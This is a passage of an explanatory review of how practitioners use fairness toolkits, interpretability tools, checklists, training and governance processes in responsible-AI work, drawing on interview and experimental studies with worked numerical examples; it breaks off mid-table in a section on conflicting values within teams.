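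### Running every metric

AI Fairness 360 offered more than 70 metrics when Deng and colleagues ran their study, and a newcomer has little basis for choosing among them. For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 practitioners. Twenty had used Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360, and the other 10 had no practical experience with algorithmic fairness. All 30 described how they would build a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The 10 newcomers then had a tutorial on one of the toolkits and attempted a similar task, predicting who would make heavy use of medical services.

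Twelve of the 30 took the toolkit at face value, applying every available metric without considering what each meant. They judged the model satisfactory if certain metrics, often picked arbitrarily, reached a particular value.

This makes it easy to report a favourable result. In the earlier hiring example, a developer who ran every measure could report that 90% of qualified people in each group made the shortlist and leave out the selection rates of 60% and 30%. The reported figures would be correct, but they would give a very different impression from the whole table.

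The more metrics a developer runs, the easier it is to find one on which the model does well. If a model had a 10% chance of passing each of 20 unrelated metrics, it would pass at least one 88% of the time. Real metrics overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the problem remains. Balayn and colleagues describe careless choices, not deliberate concealment, but a manager who sees only the final chart may be unable to tell the two apart. Teams could reduce both by choosing a metric and writing down their reason before they see any results.

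### Trusting a plot

Practitioners also use interpretability tools, which show how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. One might show that a hiring model relies heavily on part-time work. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested two of these tools, InterpretML and SHAP, with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each participant received one tool, a short tutorial, and a model that predicted whether a person had earned more than $50,000 in 1994.

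The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. Suppose 200 people really are 38 and 60 of them (30%) are high earners. Giving that age to 200 other high earners raises the share to 260 out of 400, or 65%. The plot of age against predicted income then has a spike at 38 that comes entirely from the filled-in values.

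Four of the 11 noticed something wrong with the spike. One who missed it said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, yet rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

The plot accurately showed that the model predicted higher incomes at age 38. The mistake was to treat this as a fact about 38-year-olds. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) draws the same distinction in its review of 181 papers that use SHAP or a similar tool, LIME. It counts a paper as misusing the tool if it treats an explanation of a model's predictions as evidence about real outcomes.

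Kaur and colleagues followed up with a survey of 197 data scientists. About half saw the normal plots, and the rest saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for release. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model favourably for release. Fewer than 6% could accurately explain what the scores meant on any of the three kinds of plot.

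That study could not show whether people would have done better without the tools. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with 119 practitioners that made this comparison. Those with interpretability tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without them, and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute the result to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. A convincing plot may give them such an answer before they have examined the data.

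This is stronger evidence of harm than the two studies of fairness toolkits provide, because neither of those randomly assigned people to work with or without a toolkit. But it concerns a different kind of tool, and a fairness toolkit might still lead people to look harder at their data by showing them a gap they had not thought to check.

### Whether toolkits broaden or narrow the view of harm

In *Towards Fairness in Practice*, Richardson and colleagues (2021) asked 20 practitioners to make important decisions in a simulated scenario using fairness toolkits. They found that the toolkits very strongly influenced those decisions, although the presentation of the results needed much improvement. But according to Deng and colleagues, Richardson's team had selected the toolkit results that participants reviewed. The participants therefore skipped the stages at which people in the tutoring study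 went wrong, such as preparing the data and writing the code. Developers may be willing to act on a fairness result if someone competent produces it for them.

Before the tutorial, the newcomers interviewed by Balayn and colleagues did not naturally think about algorithmic fairness. Afterwards they discussed whether their model's outputs might be unfair, how fairness metrics conflicted with one another and with accuracy, and what they could do about it. One said that seeing the toolkit work "made me realize that it's not only about the dataset".

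The tutorial may not account for the whole effect, since the researchers also questioned participants about harms during the interview. When asked whether the toolkit had changed their outlook, one participant credited the whole discussion more than the toolkit. In Boyd's datasheet experiment, questions also prompted people to raise ethical issues.

Balayn and colleagues found no sign that the toolkits made people pay more or less attention to harms that the software does not measure, such as the possibility that a hospital should not use such a model at all, or that training it consumes too much energy. More than half of the practitioners with greater fairness experience did worry about toolkits, for example that they could narrow critical thinking or encourage people to look only for technical solutions. These are informed opinions, but they do not show that anyone's thinking became narrower.

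The evidence therefore suggests that a toolkit leads newcomers to consider one more type of harm, but has little effect on whether they consider others. The clearest case of narrowing is the switch to classification in the tutoring study, where the software affected how participants saw the task itself. People may also stop working too early on the harm the toolkit measures, if they take a good score as proof that the model is fair.

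### How much experience helps

If inexperience causes these mistakes, practitioners should make fewer of them as they gain experience. The interviews by Balayn and colleagues fit that pattern. Six of the 10 people with no fairness experience took the toolkits at face value, compared with four of nine with moderate experience and two of 11 with the most. But the groups are small. If experience made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between the least and most experienced groups would still occur by chance about one time in twelve.

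Even if the pattern is real, experience may not be the cause. People who think carefully about harm may be more likely to seek it out. The researchers recruited some participants through the toolkits' own online communities, whose members had already chosen to spend time on fairness.

The kind of experience seemed to matter more than the amount. Half of those who had learned about the metrics mainly through code looked at every metric without considering what it meant. The seven participants who had spent more time with researchers, and the three who had worked with teams from other disciplines, all judged their choices according to the case. One person whose ethics course had used case studies identified several harms, while none of the four whose ethics courses had introduced toolkits reflected on any harm during the interview. Five people are too few to settle how to teach the subject,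 but the result is a reason not to treat a lesson on Fairlearn as an education in ethics.

Noritsyna reached a similar conclusion in the Delft thesis, which compared practitioners with and without toolkit experience. Practitioners seemed to differ less by toolkit experience than by whether they had training or jobs in ethics and fairness. Toolkit users were more likely to bring up fairness metrics, but they knew the researchers had recruited them for their toolkit experience. Several had also worked directly for the toolkits' developers.

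The thesis should not count as independent confirmation, because the two studies seem to rest on largely the same interviews. They share a design, a pair of medical tasks and at least one nearly identical quotation, and Balayn co-supervised the thesis.

The two accounts nevertheless differ on whether general experience of machine learning helps people recognize harms. Balayn and colleagues report that people with more experience thought of more harms, and in greater depth, even if they had never worked on fairness. Noritsyna found that senior data scientists also missed many sources of harm and concentrated on problems such as missing values that could make the model less accurate. If the interviews were largely the same, the difference probably comes from how the researchers interpreted them. Neither account is strong evidence by itself.

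The survey by Kaur and colleagues is larger and offers some evidence that experience helps. People who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to release the model. But experience was only weakly related to caution. Its correlation with confidence in the model was −0.27, so it accounted for about 7% of the variation in confidence. One respondent with two months' experience was worried by the spike at ages 35 to 39, while another with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in plots that the researchers had deliberately scrambled.

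People who know how to use a toolkit may still have reasons not to. Practitioners told Noritsyna that a toolkit was hard to add to an existing system, or that nobody required them to look at fairness. A senior data scientist described teams where nobody wanted the extra responsibility. Inexperience is also an obstacle, and better training could help these people use a toolkit well, but it would not give them a reason to start.

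### Training and learning on the job

Many researchers respond to these findings by recommending more training. The 2026 review of industry practice by Deng and colleagues cites 16 papers that call for opportunities to learn about responsible AI at work. It also mentions proposals to add fairness and transparency to requirements engineering, the part of a software course where students learn to decide what a system must do. Students might then treat fairness as a requirement from the start, like speed or security, rather than a final check.

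Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024), in *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, examined how people learn responsible-AI work. They interviewed 16 practitioners with some experience of it and 24 people who had created training or learning materials, across 16 organisations. Most had learned on the job, by searching company websites, reading research papers, following researchers on social media and asking colleagues. Many worried about the quality of what they found. A newcomer might also not know which term to search for, since one company had variously used "responsible AI", "fairness" and "human-centred" machine learning.

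The training often had the same limits as the toolkits. Lessons commonly taught people to compare a model's performance across groups, run Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360, and complete the company's review process. Trainers chose technical exercises partly to appeal to engineers and partly because they are easier to mark. An instructor can check whether a learner has calculated a true positive rate correctly, but has no answer key for whether the learner chose the right harm to investigate.

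One trainer described an exercise in which learners reproduced a method for removing gender bias from the numerical representations of words. The trainer worried that people would conclude they could solve gender bias with "some linear algebra", but also thought that without the exercise they might not care about the problem at all. Trainers often have to make this compromise. A narrow exercise may be a good first lesson if a second one follows.

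Employers' demands make a second lesson less likely. Trainers told Madaio and colleagues that small-group discussion worked better for questions about society and values, but that companies preferred short courses that many employees could take alone. One trainer considered using a five-minute video. Learners often wanted to know exactly what to do to pass the review, but trainers feared that a simple list would encourage box-ticking.

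Practitioners also wanted to learn how to start a difficult conversation with a colleague or justify the work to people above them. A developer may need these skills to get a problem fixed, but a lesson on metrics does not teach them. Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio (2025), in *The Conduit by which Change Happens*, studied learning between colleagues through workshops with 21 people who teach responsible AI in industry. They found that this learning continues through key phases of the work. It can therefore happen without a separate course, but it requires colleagues who know the subject and have time to share it.

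Everyone in the 2024 interviews had already worked on responsible AI or created materials about it, so they were probably more motivated than most developers. The interviews recorded what people learned and wanted to learn, but not what they later did in their product work, so they cannot show whether training leads a team to make different decisions.

Newer training is meant to go further than the toolkits. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes a three-hour session in which small groups identify ethical issues in a realistic case, link them to standard requirements, and choose up to eight practical measures. In one exercise, a self-driving taxi stops at a hospital entrance and blocks an ambulance for two minutes, and the group has to decide what to change in the design or the company's procedures. The limit of eight forces participants to set priorities,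 as a real team would have to.

The 11 pilots ran between April and October 2026 and had more than 400 participants in total, but only one, with 15 participants, was specifically for working AI researchers, engineers and developers. Technical experts sometimes fixed on one technical problem and overlooked other concerns, which is close to what happened with the toolkits. Beginners tended to jump to extremes, such as arguing that nobody should build a system because it might be biased. Facilitators could respond by asking what would change a participant's mind, which software and recorded lectures cannot easily do.

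Prégent and Grinbaum used the pilots to improve the materials and did not measure what participants learned. They say future work should examine whether the training helps people address ethical issues in the systems they design. The case for training is plausible but largely untested. In the bootcamp experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, most engineers failed to follow even a short, readable guide, which gives some reason for caution.

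### Generative AI

Experience with fairness toolkits may also be less useful for generative AI. A hiring model either shortlists a person or does not, so a developer can count the decisions for each group. A chatbot's answer may have no correct version, and the person asking may not belong to any recorded group. A selection rate or a true positive rate then has no obvious meaning. The team can score the answers, for instance as harmful or harmless, but someone must first decide what counts as harmful.

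Several trainers told Madaio and colleagues that they had begun to teach adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model produce harmful outputs so that its designers can prevent them. This avoids the problem of choosing among 70 metrics, but it can also give misleadingly good results.

Suppose a team tries 300 prompts, chosen at random from those that real users send, and gets no harmful answers. The true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 1%, because a model with that rate would pass such a test about one time in twenty. In 100,000 conversations, that could mean 1,000 of them. Adversarial testers instead look for the prompts most likely to cause trouble. This finds problems faster, but the result depends heavily on what the testers think to try. A group of engineers might miss an insult that speakers of another language would recognise at once. Yet the lessons that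 Madaio and colleagues heard about mostly covered how to run the tests, and paid less attention to who should take part and why.

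## What toolkits leave out, and whether fitting them to the setting helps

Many toolkits, like the lessons on adversarial testing, give little guidance on who should take part in the work. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) read the text of 27 AI ethics toolkits to see who the designers expected to use them, and for what work. The researchers found 57 candidates in May and June 2021, partly by typing phrases such as "AI fairness toolkit" into Google, as a practitioner might. They chose 27 that gave specific guidance, showed some sign of use and differed from one another. These included code libraries, worksheets, checklists and packs of cards.

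### What the toolkits' designers had in mind

Technology companies helped make 16 of the 27 toolkits. Most of the intended users were people who build software. Six toolkits were for developers, six for data scientists and five for designers, with some overlap, and only one was for executives. Much of the work the toolkits called for was technical, such as measuring a model's bias inside a particular programming environment, even when the documentation described fairness as a "sociotechnical" problem, meaning it depends on people and institutions as well as software.

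Many of the toolkits' designers advised teams to talk to people outside the company but gave little help with doing so. Microsoft, in its Harms Modeling toolkit, told teams to seek information from people who might experience harm, but Wong and colleagues found no guidance in it on how to identify those people or work with them. A team that wanted to consult rejected job applicants would have to work out how to reach them, whether to pay them, and what to do if they objected to the whole product. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit was an exception, as it gives community groups questions to ask policymakers and companies that sell automated systems.

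The toolkits included even less on persuading managers. Most of their designers seemed to assume that a better decision would follow once a developer had reflected on a problem and discussed it with the team. The design firm IDEO recommended in a set of cards that anyone on a team should feel able to raise a "Pause flag", but a developer also needs to know what to do when a manager ignores the flag. Only one of the 27 toolkits, Design Ethically, included resources for organising at work.

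A few designers tried to win over leaders by presenting ethics as a way to reduce business risk or gain an advantage. Wong and colleagues accept that this can give practitioners access to budgets and procedures they would otherwise lack, but warn that a company persuaded this way may pursue fairness only where it benefits the business. They recommend that toolkits help practitioners argue for time and money, identify who holds power in the organisation, and act together.

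This study is good evidence of what toolkits contained in 2021, but it can't show that a chapter on persuading managers would have changed anyone's decisions. Some companies may have covered the missing subjects in their own procedures. The researchers chose the toolkits for variety, so the study's counts don't describe the whole field. Toolkits also change, and Fairlearn's developers have since added material on social science concepts to its user guide.

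### Writing a checklist with its users

One response to these omissions is co-design, in which the people who will use a tool help design it. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, used this method to write the fairness checklist that Microsoft published. They had reason to be careful, because other industries had introduced checklists badly. Aircraft manufacturers wrote many of the early checklists for airline pilots, and airlines seldom adapted them. Pilots skipped items that seemed redundant or combined several, and so missed critical actions. Surgeons at first refused to use checklists.

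The researchers recruited 48 practitioners who worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects at 12 technology companies. Fifteen were product or program managers and 13 were data scientists or machine learning engineers. The rest included designers, software engineers, researchers, consultants and content editors.

The work began with 14 interviews about how people handled fairness and what they would want from a checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some of their colleagues drafted a list from earlier checklists and research. The draft covered six stages, from first imagining a system to changing it after launch, with six to 14 items each.

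The researchers then held 27 workshops with 38 of the practitioners. Participants used sticky notes to show what they wanted to change, add or remove, and put coloured dots on items that would be particularly easy or hard. After the first eight workshops, the researchers revised the checklist and drew storyboards of good and bad ways for a company to introduce it. Participants in the other 19 workshops commented on both and sketched storyboards of their own. The researchers also looked for moments when teams already paused their work, so that the checklist would not need a separate meeting at every stage.

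Most participants liked the idea of a checklist. They said their fairness work depended on a few enthusiasts and on chance, such as an engineer happening to notice a problem. One said that teams short of time first drop whatever isn't part of an official process. Another wanted an equivalent of software security's "big red button", so that people could stop a launch without colleagues calling them troublemakers.

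Several participants feared that a checklist would lead to box-ticking. One recalled people completing security checklists and wrongly assuming that their software was secure. Another said that teams could easily game any item that set a numerical target. A third said that companies often reward product managers for appearing to have done the right thing.

The researchers therefore left out numerical thresholds and used open instructions such as "define fairness criteria". In the earlier hiring example, a team could meet a required selection ratio of 0.8 by adding 18 people from group B at random. An instruction to define fairness criteria would at least make the team discuss whether that ratio was the right measure. But open instructions also make it easier for a team in a hurry to tick the box with a vague sentence.

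Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist* also warns that considering each group separately can hide harm to people who belong to more than one. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants in each of four groups, and shortlists 30 younger men, 70 younger women, 70 older men and 30 older women. The selection rate is 50% for men, for women, for younger people and for older people, so comparing by sex or by age alone shows no gap. Yet an older woman has less than half the chance of an older man. A team that follows the warning still has to choose which combinations to check. Five characteristics with two categories each give 32 groups, many of them probably too small to measure reliably.

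### The support practitioners wanted

Participants told Madaio and colleagues that a checklist would work only if senior managers made fairness a priority. They pointed to accessibility, the practice of making products usable by people with disabilities. Teams used to launch products despite known accessibility problems, but now those problems "definitely block shipping". A formal list of checks had helped because it let one person raise a problem without seeming difficult.

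They also wanted product managers to adapt the list, and they wanted examples of completed documents and better methods for consulting people outside the company. Some wanted fairness to count in the metrics the company used to judge their teams. One suggested that a vice-president could review a list every quarter that marked each product manager green, yellow or red.

That proposal is hard to reconcile with the fear of box-ticking. A coloured score would give managers a reason to spend time on fairness, but also to exaggerate their progress. The participants were aware of this risk, but the study includes no tested way to avoid it. The vice-president could reduce the risk by checking a few green projects in detail, but this would require someone with enough time and expertise.

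The researchers measured what practitioners wanted, not what they did with the finished checklist. They planned pilot studies with teams but had not yet run them. They recruited participants through mailing lists, social media and their own contacts, so the participants were probably more interested in fairness than most of their colleagues.

### The work of adapting a general list

The checklist's designers told users to customise it but did not explain how. Four years later, Madaio, Chen and colleagues examined what customising it involved (*Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, 2024). They interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations for about an hour each. Three of the practitioners had already used the checklist. The researchers asked each person to describe a recent project, adapt the checklist to it while thinking aloud, and sketch how the team would carry out the adaptation.

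Participants first had to decide which items to keep, change or remove. One participant who worked on healthcare described adding concerns such as the US law that protects patients' medical information. That participant's team discussed its ethics checklist in a half-day kickoff meeting or a separate session. Others wanted to rearrange the items by theme because their projects did not follow the six stages.

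Next they had to fit the list into existing work. One participant wanted to attach it to the company's privacy review because colleagues were already tired of reviews. This could save time, but the researchers warn that fairness might then become a minor part of privacy. Other participants wanted the items in their project-management software, which did not always allow it.

Turning an item into a task was harder. One participant loved the question about who would gain or lose power from a system, but expected colleagues to ask, "Well, what do I do about that?" For a hiring tool, a recruiter might interview ten rejected applicants by the end of the month and report their objections to the product manager. None of these details are in the general question, and someone would also have to free up the recruiter's time.

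Participants usually expected product managers to adapt the list, but were much less sure who should judge whether a team had completed an item properly. One wanted an adviser trained in responsible AI to approve the work, but did not know who had the authority to stop a project after a bad result. Another called creating the team's version a "gray zone" that nobody clearly owned.

*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023) describes similar "bridging" work, in which practitioners fit ideas about fairness to a particular product, though this is not in their job descriptions. A company that counts only the hours spent running fairness software will miss much of the work needed to use it.

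The extra work can also be useful. One participant said that discussing the checklist early gave the team something to refer to later. When someone asked why race or gender was in a model, the team could recall that it needed the information to measure the model's effect on each group. This is one person's account of one team, but an early discussion might keep developers from deleting such information, a common mistake in the tutoring study.

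Madaio and colleagues relied on what individuals remembered or imagined, and did not watch any team adapt the checklist over time. Three of them had also helped to write the checklist. The interviews are better evidence of the work involved than of its benefits.

### Where general guidance fits badly

Guidance can fail to fit the social setting where people use a system. Audit-AI, a tool for measuring discrimination in data and predictions, draws its statistical tests from US employment rules. Wong and colleagues point out that its designers do not ask whether the same definition of fairness makes sense elsewhere.

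A hypothetical hospital uses a model to select patients for urgent treatment. The treatment is needed by 200 of 1,000 older patients and 50 of 1,000 younger ones. A model that made no mistakes would therefore select 20% of the older patients and 5% of the younger ones. The ratio of those rates is 0.25, far below the four-fifths threshold used in US hiring. A model that selected 100 patients from each group would have a perfect ratio of 1, but at least 100 older patients would go without urgent treatment they needed. The hospital should care more about how many urgent cases the model misses in each group than about this ratio.

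A toolkit can also be a poor fit for the type of application. A music service, for instance, ranks many songs for each listener, and there is no single correct ranking. Its rankings affect both listeners, who want songs they like, and musicians, who want an audience. If women recorded 40% of the songs but received 20% of the recommendations, a toolkit could calculate the gap, but the service would still have to decide whether to aim for 40% or for the share that listeners already choose.

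Researchers at Spotify wrote a checklist for bias in recommended content. Madaio and colleagues describe it as much more specific than most checklists and one of the few that practitioners seem to have helped design. They also cite research in which practitioners struggled to apply standard fairness measures to chatbots, search engines and essay-marking software.

Guidance may also be for the wrong stage of development. The UK government's Data Ethics Workbook covers only the collection and analysis of data, so it offers little to a team whose product is already in use. Participants in the 2020 workshops said their teams tracked revenue, speed and the number of users after launch, but not fairness, even when they had tested for it beforehand. Consultants had the further difficulty of handing the finished system to a customer.

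Teams that build on another company's model can have the opposite problem. A checklist may tell them to examine how people labelled the training data, but the other company has already made those choices. Suppose its labellers marked ordinary phrases in one dialect as rude. The team cannot give them better instructions and may not know about the problem. It needs guidance on testing the finished model with speakers of that dialect. In 2024, Madaio and colleagues expected the spread of general-purpose language models to make this kind of adapting necessary for many more teams.

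### More than one gap between principle and practice

Fitting guidance to the setting should help if developers share its aims and only need to know how to apply them. But in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue that the difficulty often starts earlier, with what people recognise as an ethical problem. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the two University of Bath researchers interviewed 14 people from law enforcement, business, research and survivor-support organisations who worked on AI for combating human trafficking. Their work had an obvious moral purpose, so indifference to ethics could not easily explain their different choices.

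Participants differed sharply over privacy. One participant's organisation had built a chatbot for people who might be victims of exploitation. Because an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, the chatbot has no accounts, does not collect internet addresses and includes a quick-exit button. Another participant, who investigated trafficking on the dark web, wanted to combine as much personal data as possible to find victims. This person accepted a duty to protect the data once collected, but thought privacy should not hinder the search.

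Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four points at which a concern can disappear:

- **Perception.** People may not recognise the concern. Asked whether an investigative system could lead to profiling by nationality, one participant had nothing to add.
- **Judgement.** They may recognise it but give something else priority. A participant who worked on software for rating supply chains said, "we still need to drive revenue first."
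- **Action.** They may lack the means to act. One researcher wanted to spend time with the people who would use a forced-labour tool, but the fellowship provided no money or contacts for this.
- **The finished system.** The concern may shape a design that nobody deploys or maintains. One participant described tools that came to an end when staff left.

In all four cases on this list, a concern fails to influence the system people use, so the word "gap" still fits. But a clearer checklist will not solve the problem, because the remedy depends on where the concern was lost. Training might help someone who has not noticed a risk of profiling, but it would do little for the researcher without a budget.

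The interviews also suggest that letting a team tailor its own guidance is risky. The investigator might turn a general item on privacy into a list of ways to store data securely, which would fit the team's work well but omit the question of whether the team should collect the data at all. Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend that teams involve affected communities when defining the problem, and record who made each trade-off and why.

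They also think a checklist alone may be too rigid for decisions that come up during a project. One team considered collecting photographs to tell apart workers with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the developers decided photographs would put the workers at too much risk. An auditor who examined only the finished database would find no photographs and might never learn that the team had made an important ethical choice.

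The researchers relied on participants' accounts and did not observe the systems in use. They interviewed no survivors, and the sample was too small and varied to show how often each kind of loss occurs. Commercial developers may also be less committed to an ethical purpose than people who work against trafficking. The participants' disagreement shows that even people who share a purpose can want very different things from the same guidance.

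### Tailoring with a language model

Adapting guidance by hand is slow, so some researchers have tried to automate part of it. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built Farsight, a tool for people who create applications by writing prompts (instructions for a language model). Many of these people have no background in AI, and they may need to write only a prompt to get a working prototype.

Farsight works inside the program where developers write their prompts. It converts a prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses those numbers to search a database of AI incidents for news articles about similar applications. A language model then generates possible uses of the application, people it might affect and harms it might cause. Someone designing an English-to-French translator, for example, sees an alert symbol that opens a sidebar with these results. They can edit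 the generated entries or add their own.

Wang and colleagues developed the design with 10 Google employees. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI normally thought about harms while writing prompts, but none of the other six did. The participants also rated possible features from "not at all helpful" to "extremely helpful". Incidents related to the user's own prompt scored 3.3 on average, compared with 2.4 for the latest incidents of any kind. Ratings from ten people are weak evidence that incidents are more helpful when they relate to the user's work.

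The researchers then tested the finished tool with 42 people. After using it, participants were better at identifying a prompt's potential harms on their own. They also found it more useful and easier to use than existing resources, and said it encouraged them to think about the application's users and about less immediate harms.

This goes beyond user satisfaction because it shows an improvement in a relevant skill, but it does not show that anyone built a safer application. The version studied did not help people reduce the harms they identified, and someone who knows about a harm may still release the prototype unchanged. Users might also start to ignore the alert after seeing it many times, as people often do with security warnings.

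The tool can make a general list more specific with little effort from the user, but it works from the prompt. A developer writing a prompt for a translation app would not normally mention that a hospital plans to use the app for discharge instructions, or that their manager has refused to delay the launch, so someone who knows these things still has to supply them.

### Tailoring a law to one company

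Other researchers have fitted guidance to legal requirements. In 2024, Edyta Bogucka and colleagues worked with AI practitioners and compliance experts to design a template for impact assessment reports, which record how an AI system might affect people. In *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos group the template with efforts to create tools for development teams, rather than with studies of what happens when a team puts requirements into practice. By that account, the template shows how practitioners and experts can shape a document together, but not that the document changes a team's decisions.

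Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed a team after it had chosen what to do. They studied a start-up that makes AI tools for training and supporting industrial workers and has about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer. The company's products were not high-risk under the EU AI Act, which sets binding requirements for AI systems in Europe, but its leaders wanted to prepare for possible future obligations.

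The researchers turned the relevant parts of the law into 14 requirements. In November 2025, eight employees discussed them in a 90-minute workshop. In small groups, the employees recorded what the company already did and suggested further steps. Everyone then placed the suggestions on a chart by likely impact and required effort. The researchers and the company's chief technology officer turned the results into a 12-month plan, and the company entered concrete tasks in its ordinary project software.

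Participants gave high ratings to work that would help users or developers, but they saw technical documentation and formal risk management as a lot of effort for little benefit. The researchers tracked three tasks over the next eight weeks.

| Task | Approximate effort | Result | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record what the AI system does | 32 hours | The team installed monitoring software, including in the live product | The records identified the customer organisation but not the individual user |
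| Tell users that they are dealing with AI | 2 hours | A review found that existing names, icons and messages were sufficient, so the product stayed the same | The team considered using clearer icons throughout |
| Document the system's structure | 8 hours | The governance officer and three developers drew diagrams | The documentation was incomplete, and developers thought its value beyond compliance was negligible |

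Unlike the checklist and Farsight studies, this one recorded a change to a product in use. The monitoring software lets engineers trace what happened when a customer reports an error. But work on it took up about three-quarters of the 42 hours spent on the three tasks, and the developers already wanted it for finding faults. The workshop may have brought the work forward or helped to justify it. The study included no similar company that held no workshop, so it can't show how much difference the workshop made. The researchers also didn't measure whether the change prevented any harm.

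The survey results are also mixed. One participant wrote afterwards that governance seemed "less like a necessary evil", but seven of the eight still agreed that governance requirements competed with product improvements for time and resources. Participants gave their names on the surveys, and one of the researchers was the colleague responsible for governance, so some may have answered more favourably out of politeness. The company also had unusually favourable conditions, including leaders who supported the work and existing certificates in information security and AI management.

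The low ratings for documentation point to a limit of letting developers set priorities. Developers reasonably preferred tasks that they could see improving the product. But an outside inspector needs documentation most when developers are wrong about their product, and developers seldom know when they are wrong. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos accept that external oversight requires evidence even if the team gets little from producing it. A company that tailors its obligations should therefore not drop one just because developers find it useless.

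### General or tailored guidance

A general tool can reach many teams, but each team has to work out what it means. Tailoring the tool makes its instructions clearer, though someone has to pay for that work and the result may not suit the next project. The better choice depends partly on how many teams have similar products.

Suppose a company needs 300 hours to write each of four specialised checklists, for hiring, health, recommendations and chatbots. Each team then spends 10 hours applying one of them, compared with 40 hours adapting a general list. Writing the four lists takes 1,200 hours and using them saves each team 30, so the company saves time overall only if more than 40 teams use them. A large technology company might have that many teams, but a start-up would not, and would probably have to use the general list or one that somebody else had written.

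Reusing a tailored version has its own risks. Madaio and colleagues mention a team that adapted a documentation template for one dataset, then reused it for another that seemed similar. The adapted template lacked sections that turned out to be crucial for the second dataset. Tailored guidance can also go out of date. If the EEOC rescinds its guidelines on employee selection, the designers of a tool like Audit-AI will have to reconsider rules they built into it, whereas a general instruction to check the relevant law would still apply.

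The simple calculation also ignores the benefits of adaptation. Participants in the 2024 interviews thought the discussions taught people to notice problems and gave the team a common vocabulary. A company that buys a finished checklist for its industry may save the 30 hours but lose some of that learning. This is a reason to leave a few important questions open, an approach Madaio and colleagues call "positive ambiguity". They admit that nobody knows how far a team can adapt a tool before it stops reflecting what its designers intended.

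A company could try to get some of both benefits by letting teams reword, reorder and add items freely but requiring a written reason for each deletion. Someone outside the team would review the deletions. This would take little time, and it would make it harder for the dark-web investigator to turn a question about collecting personal data into one about storing it. The reviewer would need the authority to put an item back, which many of the practitioners in these studies lacked.

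## Interviews on conflicting values within teams

A team can agree to use a tool and still disagree about how to act on it. Suppose a product team has adopted a checklist with the item "define fairness criteria". The data scientist proposes equal error rates for men and women, the designer would rather start from users' complaints, and the lawyer objects to recording anyone's sex. If nobody can settle the disagreement, the item stays open until the release date and the team ships what it had already built.

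Researchers have interviewed the people involved to find out why tasks like this stall. These interviews rely on people's accounts of their own conduct, and those who volunteer often already care about responsible AI. For *It is currently hodgepodge*, Varanasi and Goyal (2023) interviewed 23 practitioners at 10 organisations between April and June 2022. A recruitment agency helped them find people in varied jobs who already had some experience of responsible-AI work. Five were engineers, five were product or programme managers and five worked on policy and governance. The others were designers, user researchers, senior managers, and content and support staff. Fifteen worked for large companies, and all but one worked for organisations based in the United States. Participants were asked to give examples of conflicts with colleagues and explain how they had handled them.

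This and similar studies describe four kinds of conflict. Two values can conflict with each other, or colleagues can interpret the same value differently. A person's convictions can clash with their assigned role, and people can disagree about whose job the work is.

### Values set from above or below

In some companies, individual employees decided which values their team should consider. Eight of Varanasi and Goyal's participants, at four organisations, had started or experienced such an effort. One manager called these employees "responsible innovation vigilantes". They could choose concerns that suited their product, and designers or user researchers could lead the discussion instead of engineers. But they did this on top of their ordinary work, and colleagues often did not recognise it as AI work. A product manager at an energy company took it on because a legal requirement seemed to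 be coming and nobody else wanted the job. Two participants said the extra work pushed people to give up.

In other companies, senior managers chose the values. Teams could then rely on established procedures and specialist staff, at least for privacy and security, which 18 of the 23 participants said they were comfortable discussing. But the debate might end before the people building the system joined it. One engineer at a large company assumed that such conversations took place "above my pay grade". By the time a project reached this engineer, someone had already approved it on ethical grounds. An engineer in that position has little to argue about, but no obvious occasion to report a problem that appears only in the data.

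Some companies set up a central team to advise everyone else. A manager who ran one said that some product teams arrived with a list of possible harms, some came only because a superior had told them to, and others did not know whom to contact. Varanasi and Goyal recommend a "middle-out" arrangement, in which a company gives official time and standing to the work that volunteers already do. They acknowledge that researchers still need to find or test examples of it.

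### Fairness against privacy

To find out whether a product treats groups differently, a team usually needs to know who belongs to each group. A programme manager who advised teams at a large technology company told Varanasi and Goyal that teams often try to solve a fairness problem by collecting new demographic data, and often don't realise that this creates a privacy problem.

A team may guess sensitive information from other data instead of asking people for it. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) reports on interviews with people about their attempts to use demographic data in bias checks. It defines such data broadly enough to include substitutes, such as a person's likes and dislikes. These substitutes may serve both fairness and privacy badly, even though they can look like a compromise between the two.

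Suppose a voice assistant misunderstands 20% of requests from an ethnic minority and 10% of requests from everyone else. Of 1,000 users, 200 belong to the minority. The company guesses each user's group from their name and is right 80% of the time for both groups.

| | Actually in the minority | Actually not in the minority | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed to be in the minority | 160 | 160 | 15% |
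| Guessed not to be in the minority | 40 | 640 | 10.6% |

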